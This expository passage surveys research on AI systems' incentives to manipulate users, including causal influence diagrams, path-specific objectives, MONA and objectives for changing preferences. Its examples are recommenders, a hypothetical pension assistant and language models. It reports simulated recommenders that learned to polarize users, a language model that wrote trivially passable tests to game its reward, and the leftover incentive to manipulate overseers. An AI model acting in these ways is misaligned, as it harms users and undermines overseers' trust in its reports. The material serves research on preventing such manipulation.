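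One of their tests has the same structure as the two-round recommender. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should always defect. With ordinary training, it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged.

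The news recommender in the same study had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article at the top increased their type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without a selection step. Every ten rounds, this step replaced the least accurate fifth of recommenders with copies of the most accurate fifth. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Selection was associated with more drift only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, and with less drift below that level.

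A diagram of a single recommender scored on its latest prediction would have no path from today's article through the user's interests tomorrow to the score. The selection step adds that path because it evaluates each recommender after it has had time to influence its users. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to diagram the whole process that determines which system is kept. For the pension assistant, that includes any software that chooses the wording of its messages based on how many people enrol.

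Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the path criterion itself. They drew a diagram in which a recommendation changes the user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore reward, and concluded that recommenders trained for long-term engagement can learn to manipulate opinions. They then tested whether a simulated recommender would do so when it made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing right-wing content tended to make left-wing users more likely to click left-wing content later, and seeing left-wing content tended to make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing content.

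The training population had five users. With the four who leaned left or right, the recommender learned a strategy in three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, then mostly showed content from the opposing side, which earned few clicks but hardened the user's views. In the second half, it earned clicks by showing content the user agreed with. It didn't do this with the fifth user, a centrist whose preferences it could not usefully change. The strategy carried over to partisan users outside the training population.

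Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards, though it was not designed to polarize anyone. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also suggest that the incentive was weak, which the diagram could not have shown. Everitt and colleagues concede that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives.

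In both studies, the researchers wrote the effects on users into the simulations. The experiments are good evidence that learning algorithms can find and use such effects where they exist, but they do not measure how large the effects are in real people.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Leaving out an arrow is the most dangerous error because it can hide an incentive, whereas an unnecessary arrow can at worst cause a false alarm. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a naive diagram containing only what the recommender records, namely its recommendations, the user's clicks and the reward. Every path to reward runs through the clicks, which the designer wants the system to influence, so nothing looks wrong. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends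 were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the diagram must be missing a variable for the users' interests. Recommendations can change those interests, so adding the variable exposes the incentive to influence them.

Choosing the nodes is also difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably and represent them with a single variable. In the pension example, a single node for the worker's state of mind would lie on a path to the fee whether the assistant explained the charges or frightened her, so the criterion could not distinguish the two cases. Splitting the node into beliefs and preferences helps only if the modeller can tell them apart. Her conviction that she will be poor at eighty is a belief, but it may also make her prefer saving. Carroll and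 colleagues add that an AI system may not represent people in these categories.

Even a correct diagram with well-chosen nodes does not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders mathematics exercises to improve students' results. The software has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without that incentive.

An agent may also fail to act on an incentive, for lack of data, capacity or training. *Agent Incentives* assumes optimal policies, which real systems only approximate. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of frontier language models on six tasks, found that incentives changed the models' behaviour in a bargaining task and a committee task, where the incentives were built into the task. In an inbox-sorting task, the researchers only stated the incentive in the prompt, and it had little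 effect, as they had predicted. Writing "you earn a fee for each enrolment" into the pension assistant's instructions may therefore be a poor test of how it would behave after training on enrolments.

A system can also manipulate people without any incentive to do so. Language models first learn by imitating text, including novels and websites with plenty of guilt trips and flattery. In a diagram of this training, the utility measures how well the model predicts the next word of existing text. No future reader lies on a path to that utility, so the criterion correctly finds no incentive to influence readers. The model can still learn how people manipulate one another and do the same when a conversation resembles its training text. An incentive analysis therefore cannot establish non-manipulation by itself, even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.

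### Applications to language models

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no work had applied causal influence diagrams to language models. Researchers have since done so, though mostly with simple diagrams and laboratory tasks rather than with a deployed assistant and its users.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw the diagram for systems that learn from human feedback, including language models trained on ratings. The system's behaviour affects the rater's preferences, which affect the rating. This path exists even when the interaction is a single message, because the rater reads the message before judging it. However, the person on this path is the rater, so if the pension assistant learns from paid raters and then talks to workers, the diagram shows a possible incentive to influence the raters but not whether the learned habits carry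 over to workers.

A different approach is to examine what a system is trying to achieve. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. They prove that intention requires the same kind of path as an instrumental control incentive. But the incentive is a feature of the problem an agent faces, while intention concerns the reasons for the policy it actually follows. In one of their examples, a recommender can get a view by showing either the genre a user prefers or something addictive. Both policies are optimal, so the objective alone isn't enough to predict which one the recommender will learn.

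Their definition leads to a test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. One could test the pension assistant in the same way, by telling it that the worker has already enrolled. If it then stops sending frightening messages, it was probably sending them to get her to enrol. The test doesn't require a model of her mind, but it also gives no evidence about whether the messages work on her.

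The test can give wrong results. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. With a language model, the tester guarantees an outcome by changing the prompt, and the new words may affect the response in other ways.

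*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their decision before they act. It addresses the general safety of agents rather than their influence on users. The diagram also omits whatever the agent overlooks.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest application of the 2021 criterion, and its training method was tested partly on language-model agents. The method scores each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and ignores what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent control incentives over the current and all later states and rewards, whereas their method leaves incentives only over the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An assistant trained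 this way would gain nothing in June from having worn a worker down in March. It would still gain by sending messages that look better to the overseer than they are, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval remains.

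## Training a system so that it gains nothing by changing people

The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 is more selective than MONA. It withholds only the credit a system would earn by changing chosen parts of the world, such as a worker's fear of poverty, so the system can still plan ahead in other respects.

### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no accepted ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or developers may accept a ranking but be unable to write it down. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, rewarding a system for moving the price of an asset may amount to market manipulation. A part is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

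The worker's fear of being poor at eighty seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can say how much fear is right for her, and an assistant trained on enrolments could easily raise it too far.

Removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart by pressing the right spots in the right way but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. If the worker's fear rises whenever anyone mentions old age, it is not stable, and an assistant with no incentive to frighten her may do so anyway.

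### The objective and the proof

Let Z stand for the delicate variables, a for the action the system is considering and ā for a default action. The training score for a is

E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

where Z_ā is the value the delicate variables would have had under the default. Everything else responds to the real action. (The full definition also subtracts the expected utility of the default, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.) To compute the score, the developer predicts how the worker's fear would develop after the default message. The developer then predicts enrolment as if she had received the new message but had that level of fear.

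The proof that this removes the incentive starts with a diagram of a process with many steps, in which arrows run from each step's action and ordinary state to the next delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues delete both sets of arrows from the present step onwards. If they deleted only the arrows from the action, it could still affect the delicate state through the ordinary state. For example, a message could put a chart on the worker's screen, which is ordinary state, and the chart could then frighten her. With both sets deleted, no directed path leads from the action to any delicate variable, so by the path criterion there is no incentive to control one.

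The real message can still frighten her, so the proof must connect the edited diagram to something a developer can train on. By the standard definition of a path-specific effect, an action's effect along the remaining arrows equals its total effect in a modified model, where every variable that responded to the actual delicate state responds to Z_ā instead. The training score given above is the expected utility in this modified model. A system that is optimal for the score is therefore optimal in the modified model and has only the incentives that the edited diagram admits.

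This argument does not require an accurate estimate of Z_ā. Farquhar and colleagues note that even rough estimates remove the incentive, provided they do not depend on the system's action. A developer can therefore establish this one property without a validated model of the worker's mind. An inaccurate estimate may still make the assistant worse at its job, and may lead it to favour messages with harmful side effects.

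### The two-round recommender again

Suppose the recommender from the previous section now trains on a path-specific objective, with the neutral post as the default. The training score is calculated as if the user's opinion stayed moderate, so every first post earns 0.5 expected clicks in the second round.

| First post | Clicks now | Next round, opinion held at moderate | Training score | Clicks really received |
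|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polarizing, as before | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Polarizing, with more immediate appeal | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.35 |

With the original click rates, the neutral post scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9, and the recommender gives up the extra clicks it could have gained by polarizing the user. If the polarizing post gets 0.55 clicks straight away, it scores higher, 1.05 to 1.0. The user then becomes just as polarized as she would under ordinary training, even though the change in her doesn't raise the recommender's score.

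Farquhar and colleagues interpret their method as producing a system that does not intend to change the delicate state. Ward and colleagues' test of intention leads to the same conclusion here. Even if the user were guaranteed to become polarized, this recommender would not switch to the neutral post, because the 0.05-click advantage of the post it chose comes from the first round. By this test, it does not intend to polarize her, but that probably won't satisfy anyone who objects to her being polarized.

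### Results in simulation

In a toy example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way does this. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each action as if the person's position had not changed, the agent took the long route.

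They then gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. If it knocked the person into the river by accident, it then took the short route, because the objective allows a system to respond to the delicate state. That is often desirable, since a pension assistant should notice that a worker is already worried. But an assistant that frightened her by accident could then use her fear.

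Their larger experiment used the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as fair to influence, since good recommendations ought to bring people back. Training ran for 2,000 steps, with a selection step every ten, and they repeated it with 100 random seeds. In the score used for selection, they replaced users' current interests with one of three estimates:

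- the interests users had at the start;
- interests that drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic;
- the interests users would have developed if a simulated system had recommended articles at random.

All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the third doing slightly better. They did no meaningful harm to accuracy, had no appreciable effect on loyalty and added less than 15 percent to training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

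Users' interests still drifted under every version. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even purely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender also shows them the same topics more often. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models people in the same way, with each recommendation making similar items more appealing. If real users respond this way, removing the incentive will not be enough to protect them.

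### Rewarding clicks predicted from original opinions

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler fix, which Everitt and colleagues also describe. A separate model predicts the user's clicks from the opinions she held at the start, and the recommender is rewarded for those predicted clicks, so it can't raise its reward by changing her opinions. It remains useful because it can still raise its reward by showing her the kind of posts she already likes. Farquhar and colleagues treat the fix as a special case of their own method, with the delicate state frozen at its initial value.

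A comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, describes a system that shows a user five posts in a row. The user leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks the first panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2.0 expected clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the system is instead scored using her original opinion, every panda post has a click rate of 0.4 and the five get about 0.66 expected clicks, so the system shows her cats.

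The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, or the system will again have an incentive to change them. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who each saw only one post, or assuming that seeing one post does not affect clicks on another. The commenter says this assumption is false in practice and warns that using one post per user leaves little training data. A single user's clicks are also weak evidence of her original opinions, so developers have to pool many users' data, which makes it difficult to separate users' original opinions from those the posts have influenced.

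To keep rewarding good explanations, the operator of the pension assistant would have to calculate the reward as if the worker's fear had not changed, while still counting what she learned about the scheme. This assumes that her fear can be separated from her knowledge.

### Choosing the default

In the two-round recommender, the choice of default does not affect which post wins, because it adds the same number of second-round clicks to both scores. The default matters when the value of an action depends on the delicate state. Suppose a polarizing post gets 0.4 clicks now and leads to a sequel, which moderate users click at a rate of 0.3 and polarized users at 0.8. The neutral post gets 0.5 clicks now, and all users click its sequel at a rate of 0.5, so it scores 1.0 under either default. The polarizing post scores 0.7 and loses if the neutral post is the default, but scores 1.2 and wins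 if the polarizing post is the default.

An operator that already frightens its customers could therefore choose its current practice as the default, remove the incentive as the theorem requires, and go on frightening them. Farquhar and colleagues regard a trustworthy default policy as the most principled choice, but using one requires a simulation good enough to predict how people would have changed under that policy. Without such a simulation, they suggest using a rule for how the state normally develops, or its starting value if it changes little. It is a separate question whether the way people's preferences would have changed anyway is a good standard for their welfare.

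### Effects that experiments cannot identify

An experiment could supply the path-specific scores for the original two-round recommender. It would show some users the polarizing post to measure how many clicks it gets immediately, and show others the neutral post to measure how many clicks a moderate opinion yields in the next round. This approach generally fails over longer periods.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when controlled experiments can determine such an effect. One of their examples is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors give for it. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. The answer depends on whether the same patient would get pneumonia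 with the drug and whether she would get it without, and no experiment can show both. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a "recanting witness", because it takes its value with the drug on one path and its value without the drug on another. They prove that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect whenever the graph contains a recanting witness.

The pension assistant can produce the same pattern. Suppose its message affects whether the worker opens a page about charges. Opening the page affects enrolment directly, because the enrolment button is there, and indirectly, by changing how anxious she is a week later. If the objective blocks only the route through anxiety, the page is a recanting witness.

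Suppose a trial finds that one third of workers open the page after the new message and two thirds after the default. These rates would result if one third of workers opened the page only under the new message and the other two thirds only under the default. They would also result if a third opened it under both, a third only under the default and a third under neither. Avin and colleagues use two models with these proportions in their proof. The path-specific effect can differ between the two populations, and a larger trial would not help to distinguish them.

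Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can identify their objective only for effects over a single time step. For longer effects, developers can compute it in a simulation, where they can run the same simulated person twice, or make assumptions about how a person's responses in the two situations are related. Calculating the intended score over several steps requires an accurate user model, although removing the incentive to change people does not.

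### Influence without an incentive

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue in their 2021 post *Counterfactual control incentives* that this kind of training can leave manipulation in place. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames his equipment and buys the weapon. To stop this, the developer has the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

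The fix works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better, since the player learns the same skills from facing either. It can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace, because losing to a mace makes the player overrate maces but also teaches him how to use one. The system has to predict the behavior of a player who has learned about maces but kept his original ranking, and it never observes such a player. Players might buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them, and the system's data fit both explanations equally well. If it learns the second explanation, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching new players against maces.

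More data may supply a few of the missing cases, but the players in them are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

A message about being poor at eighty could cause the same problem, because it both informs the worker of the size of her pension shortfall and frightens her. If the operator holds fear fixed and counts the effect of knowledge, the system may attribute to knowledge some enrolments that fear caused, and keep sending the message. The operator could reduce this problem by giving some workers the same facts in dry language, so that the data include people who are informed but not frightened.

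In this failure, the system calculates the score wrongly and may behave exactly as if it were trying to frighten people. The score in the recommender example was correct, and polarization was a side effect of content with more immediate appeal. Carey and colleagues had warned that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can serve as a proxy for another. Replying to the post, one of the researchers behind the incentive criterion agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. They had added the word "instrumental" to the criterion's name to make that clearer.

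### When an auditor could accept the method as evidence

An auditor could accept a path-specific objective as good evidence for the narrow claim that training gave the assistant no credit for changing certain listed parts of the worker's state. The auditor can check this from the training code and data. For the claim to hold, the estimates of the delicate state must not depend on the assistant's actions, even indirectly, and no separate selection step may reintroduce that credit.

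The later work on MONA shows how easily that can happen. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but it wrote better programs. In further experiments, the cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes. The pension assistant would have the same problem if its overseer saw June's enrolment figures before rating March's messages.

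None of the three settings in that study involves influence on a user. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee behaviour, since a model may pursue aims that the training did not reward. In theory, causal diagrams can still be used to address influence on users, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists keeping a recommender from polarizing its users as an application.

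The auditor would therefore want to see whether the path-specific objective changes the assistant's behavior. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) distinguishes analyzing causal diagrams, which it calls descriptive, from measuring whether an incentive installed in a running agent changes what the agent does. For the pension assistant, one could train versions with and without the objective and compare how often each sends frightening messages. If the rates are the same, the incentive may have been too weak to affect behavior, or knowledge may be acting as a proxy for fear in the score.

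To accept the method as evidence of non-manipulation, the auditor would also need reason to think that the worker's state of mind is stable. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) sorts audit measures by whether they rest on associations, interventions or counterfactuals. Testing stability requires an intervention, in which the auditor exposes people to a system with no incentive to change them and measures how much they change. One bad result is enough to prove instability, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree. They think it might be reasonable to assume stability for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures from many sides. A worker who discusses her pension in private with one assistant has less protection of that kind.

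## Setting limits on changes in preferences

A path-specific objective stops a system from gaining by changing someone's preferences, but they may still change a great deal as a side effect. A specifier who objects to the change itself can limit how far the worker's preferences under the pension assistant may differ from those she would have had without it. This limit is a condition on outcomes, so it applies however the operator trained the assistant. It requires a formal model of how preferences change, a baseline, and a decision about which of her preferences at different times should count.

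### A decision model for people who change

Reinforcement learning normally works with a Markov decision process, or MDP. This consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward MDP has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the sets of states and actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the system's action. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges the world. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning a reward function from someone's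 feedback cannot reliably separate them.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has an inaction policy, under which it always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states under that policy. Over H steps, a policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects, such as anxiety that doesn't raise the score. It also treats all departures from the natural evolution of a person's preferences alike, whether a worker learns that her employer matches her contributions or the assistant frightens her.

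### Why the mathematics cannot separate Bob from Diana

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system chooses at each step between showing him conspiracy material and doing nothing. Showing the material makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original preferences. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's preferences at the time | System does nothing | System shows the material |
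|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives its actions, each at the moment the system acts. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 10H. Showing him the material every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. With two steps, leaving him alone has the higher total, 20 to 0. With three, showing him the material does, 100 to 30, and the gap grows with each additional step.

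The original Bob and the conspiracy theorist therefore want opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues call a decision problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person can reach.

Having the original Bob report a larger loss when he would spend longer as a conspiracy theorist would not fix the sum, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers in reply, and the two could keep raising them with no natural stopping point.

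In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge, but after it gets her moving, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would welcome the influence on Diana but condemn the influence on Bob, yet any rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards must treat the two cases alike.

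Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on what the model leaves out. The model could include the fact that the material shown to Bob is false, for example. But someone would then have to decide which facts matter and collect them for every kind of influence an open-ended system might have. Diana's case is also open to dispute, since a trainer that overrides her wish to be left alone may be paternalistic.

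The same table could describe the worker who preferred spending in March and saving in June, whether the assistant frightened her or taught her about compound interest. The analysis already assumes that the person's reward functions, and the ways they change, are known, so even a perfect user model would leave open which preferences should take priority.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways to turn a person's changing evaluations into a single objective. The table's third column gives the best policy for Bob over three or more steps when he starts with his original preferences.

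| Objective | What it optimizes | Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's preferences at that step | Turns him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by the person's preferences at the end | Turns him | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the person's preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock preferences in, and can still change them |
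| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step alone, scored by present preferences | Leaves him alone | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
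| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one set of preferences that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Requires a value judgement, and can move people away from the selected preferences |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction under every reachable reward function, with no further improvement possible for one that costs another nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

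Recommenders trained for long-term engagement already approximate real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers approximate final reward. Under final reward, a single step is enough to justify changing Bob's preferences, because afterwards he scores that step at 100, whereas he would have scored inaction at 10.

Maximizing real-time reward can even favor influencing a person in a way they oppose both before and after. In another of the paper's examples, someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score the two at 25 and 20. Inaction is better by 5 points under either set of preferences, but the system keeps influencing the person because that earns 20 points a step, while never influencing them earns 5. Anyone who uses this objective assumes that points mean the same thing before and after the change.

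### Holding people to their original or natural preferences

Initial reward seems the safest choice, because a system has no direct reason to change preferences that its score ignores. The score is

Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁)

with θ₀ fixed at the person's starting state. This works for Bob only if he starts with his original preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to turn him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, since Bob would simply say again that he wants to stay as he is. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, and goes on encouraging them after he would have begun to doubt them.

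Optimizing the objective can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but never gets started. His assistant could motivate him, but he would then hate the life and lose 10 points a step. Initial reward ignores this loss, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one. The change in what he wants is a side effect of fulfilling his original ambition.

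Natural shifts reward tries to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then under inaction:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁)

If the worker would have become keener on saving anyway as she got older, the assistant gets credit for serving her later preferences. Path-specific objectives with a natural default belong to this family. But Derek would have kept longing to be a poet if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him to become one. The assistant also gets no credit for helping someone reach better preferences than she would have reached unaided, though people pay therapists and teachers to do this.

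### Forbidding influence, or requiring every self to agree

Constrained real-time reward forbids influence. The system may maximize the person's satisfaction at each moment, but only with policies under which her cognitive states have the same probabilities as under inaction. This rule would stop the system from steering Derek toward poetry. In most of the paper's examples, however, the only policy it permits is inaction. The pension assistant could say almost nothing, because cognitive states include beliefs, and telling the worker about the annual charge changes what she believes.

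Unambiguous desirability permits influence if nobody the person could become would object to it. A policy π satisfies it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under the reward function R_θ. Inaction always passes, so Carroll and colleagues add a tie-breaker. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that no other passing policy beats under some reward function while matching it under the rest. The combination is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable.

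It works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a future cook and Taylor as a future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both think that staying stuck is worst, as Taylor does now. The system may therefore encourage either career, but with Bob and Diana it must do nothing.

A policy must satisfy *every* reachable θ, and Θ contains every state that some policy could produce, including those that only a manipulative policy would produce. A more persuasive system can reach more states, and each new state can only shrink the set of policies that pass. Ordinary advice may be ruled out by one extreme version of the worker that the assistant could create but never would.

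Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that this criterion is too conservative to be useful, since influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They propose a limited allowance. Let π₀ be a baseline policy, which need not be inaction: for a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor. The system may use a policy π only if

Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

where E_π[θ_t] is the person's expected preference state at time t, d measures distance and B is the total influence budget. Suppose the worker would want to save 5 percent of her pay throughout the spring without the assistant. With it, she wants 6 percent in April, 7 in May and 8 in June. The assistant has used 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points of its budget.

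A second limit caps the distance at each time. Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts only the size of the gap, so the worker could still move the whole permitted distance in one afternoon. The formula also compares averages, which can hide polarization. If a moderate reader is equally likely to end up at either political extreme, her expected position is still moderate, so the measured distance is zero. The 2024 definition of influence would detect this change because it compares whole distributions.

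Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from preferences and add a condition that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. The pension assistant could then explain the charge, although any resulting change in what the worker wants would still count against its budget. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose.

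### Shortening the planning horizon

Turning Bob yields a net gain in reward only from the third step, so a developer might train the system to look no more than two steps ahead. A shorter horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible and leaves others too little time to make up for the reward they lose at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for a simple class of problems, in which the person can change only once and permanently. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, making the change will always maximise real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

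But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a system with a longer horizon may also learn that making people addicted increases its reward.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence earns more in total than inaction only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to remove an incentive to influence the person would therefore create one.

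Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. If a recommender picks each video to maximize predicted watch time for the whole session, its predictions cover everything the user watches afterwards, even though it appears to make one decision at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own data leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, if the predictions are accurate enough. The same applies to an operator who picks each pension message by its predicted effect on June's enrolments.

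### Penalizing shifts in a simulated recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate, before a new recommender was released, how it would change people. They simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Following a model from economics, these users drifted towards tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

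The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. It received only the data a real company would have, the items on offer and the user's choices, and learned from these to predict how tastes would change. This required an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, but the predictions were still fairly accurate when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

To measure shifts, they asked how much users would have valued the items they chose if they still had their initial tastes, and if they had the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random (a stand-in for having no recommender). A large drop in value in either case signals a suspicious shift. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of these two values and the value under users' actual tastes, with equal weights. The table gives results for recommenders trained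 and scored with the users' true dynamics.

| Value of chosen items under | Ordinary, one step ahead | Ordinary, long-term | Penalized, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum (rounded separately) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one region, where they happily chose items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. It also cut engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company might disagree. The improvement in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

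In a more informative test, they trained and scored recommenders with the learned user model, then checked the scores against the true dynamics. The penalized recommender had an estimated score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The unpenalized one had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate was least accurate for the recommender that changed people most. If a specification had required a score of at least 5, the unpenalized recommender would have passed on the model's estimate even though its true score was too low.

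Real users may be harder to predict because they notice when recommendations are shifting their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses users who change their behaviour to limit that shift. A user model fitted to passive users would predict their behaviour poorly.

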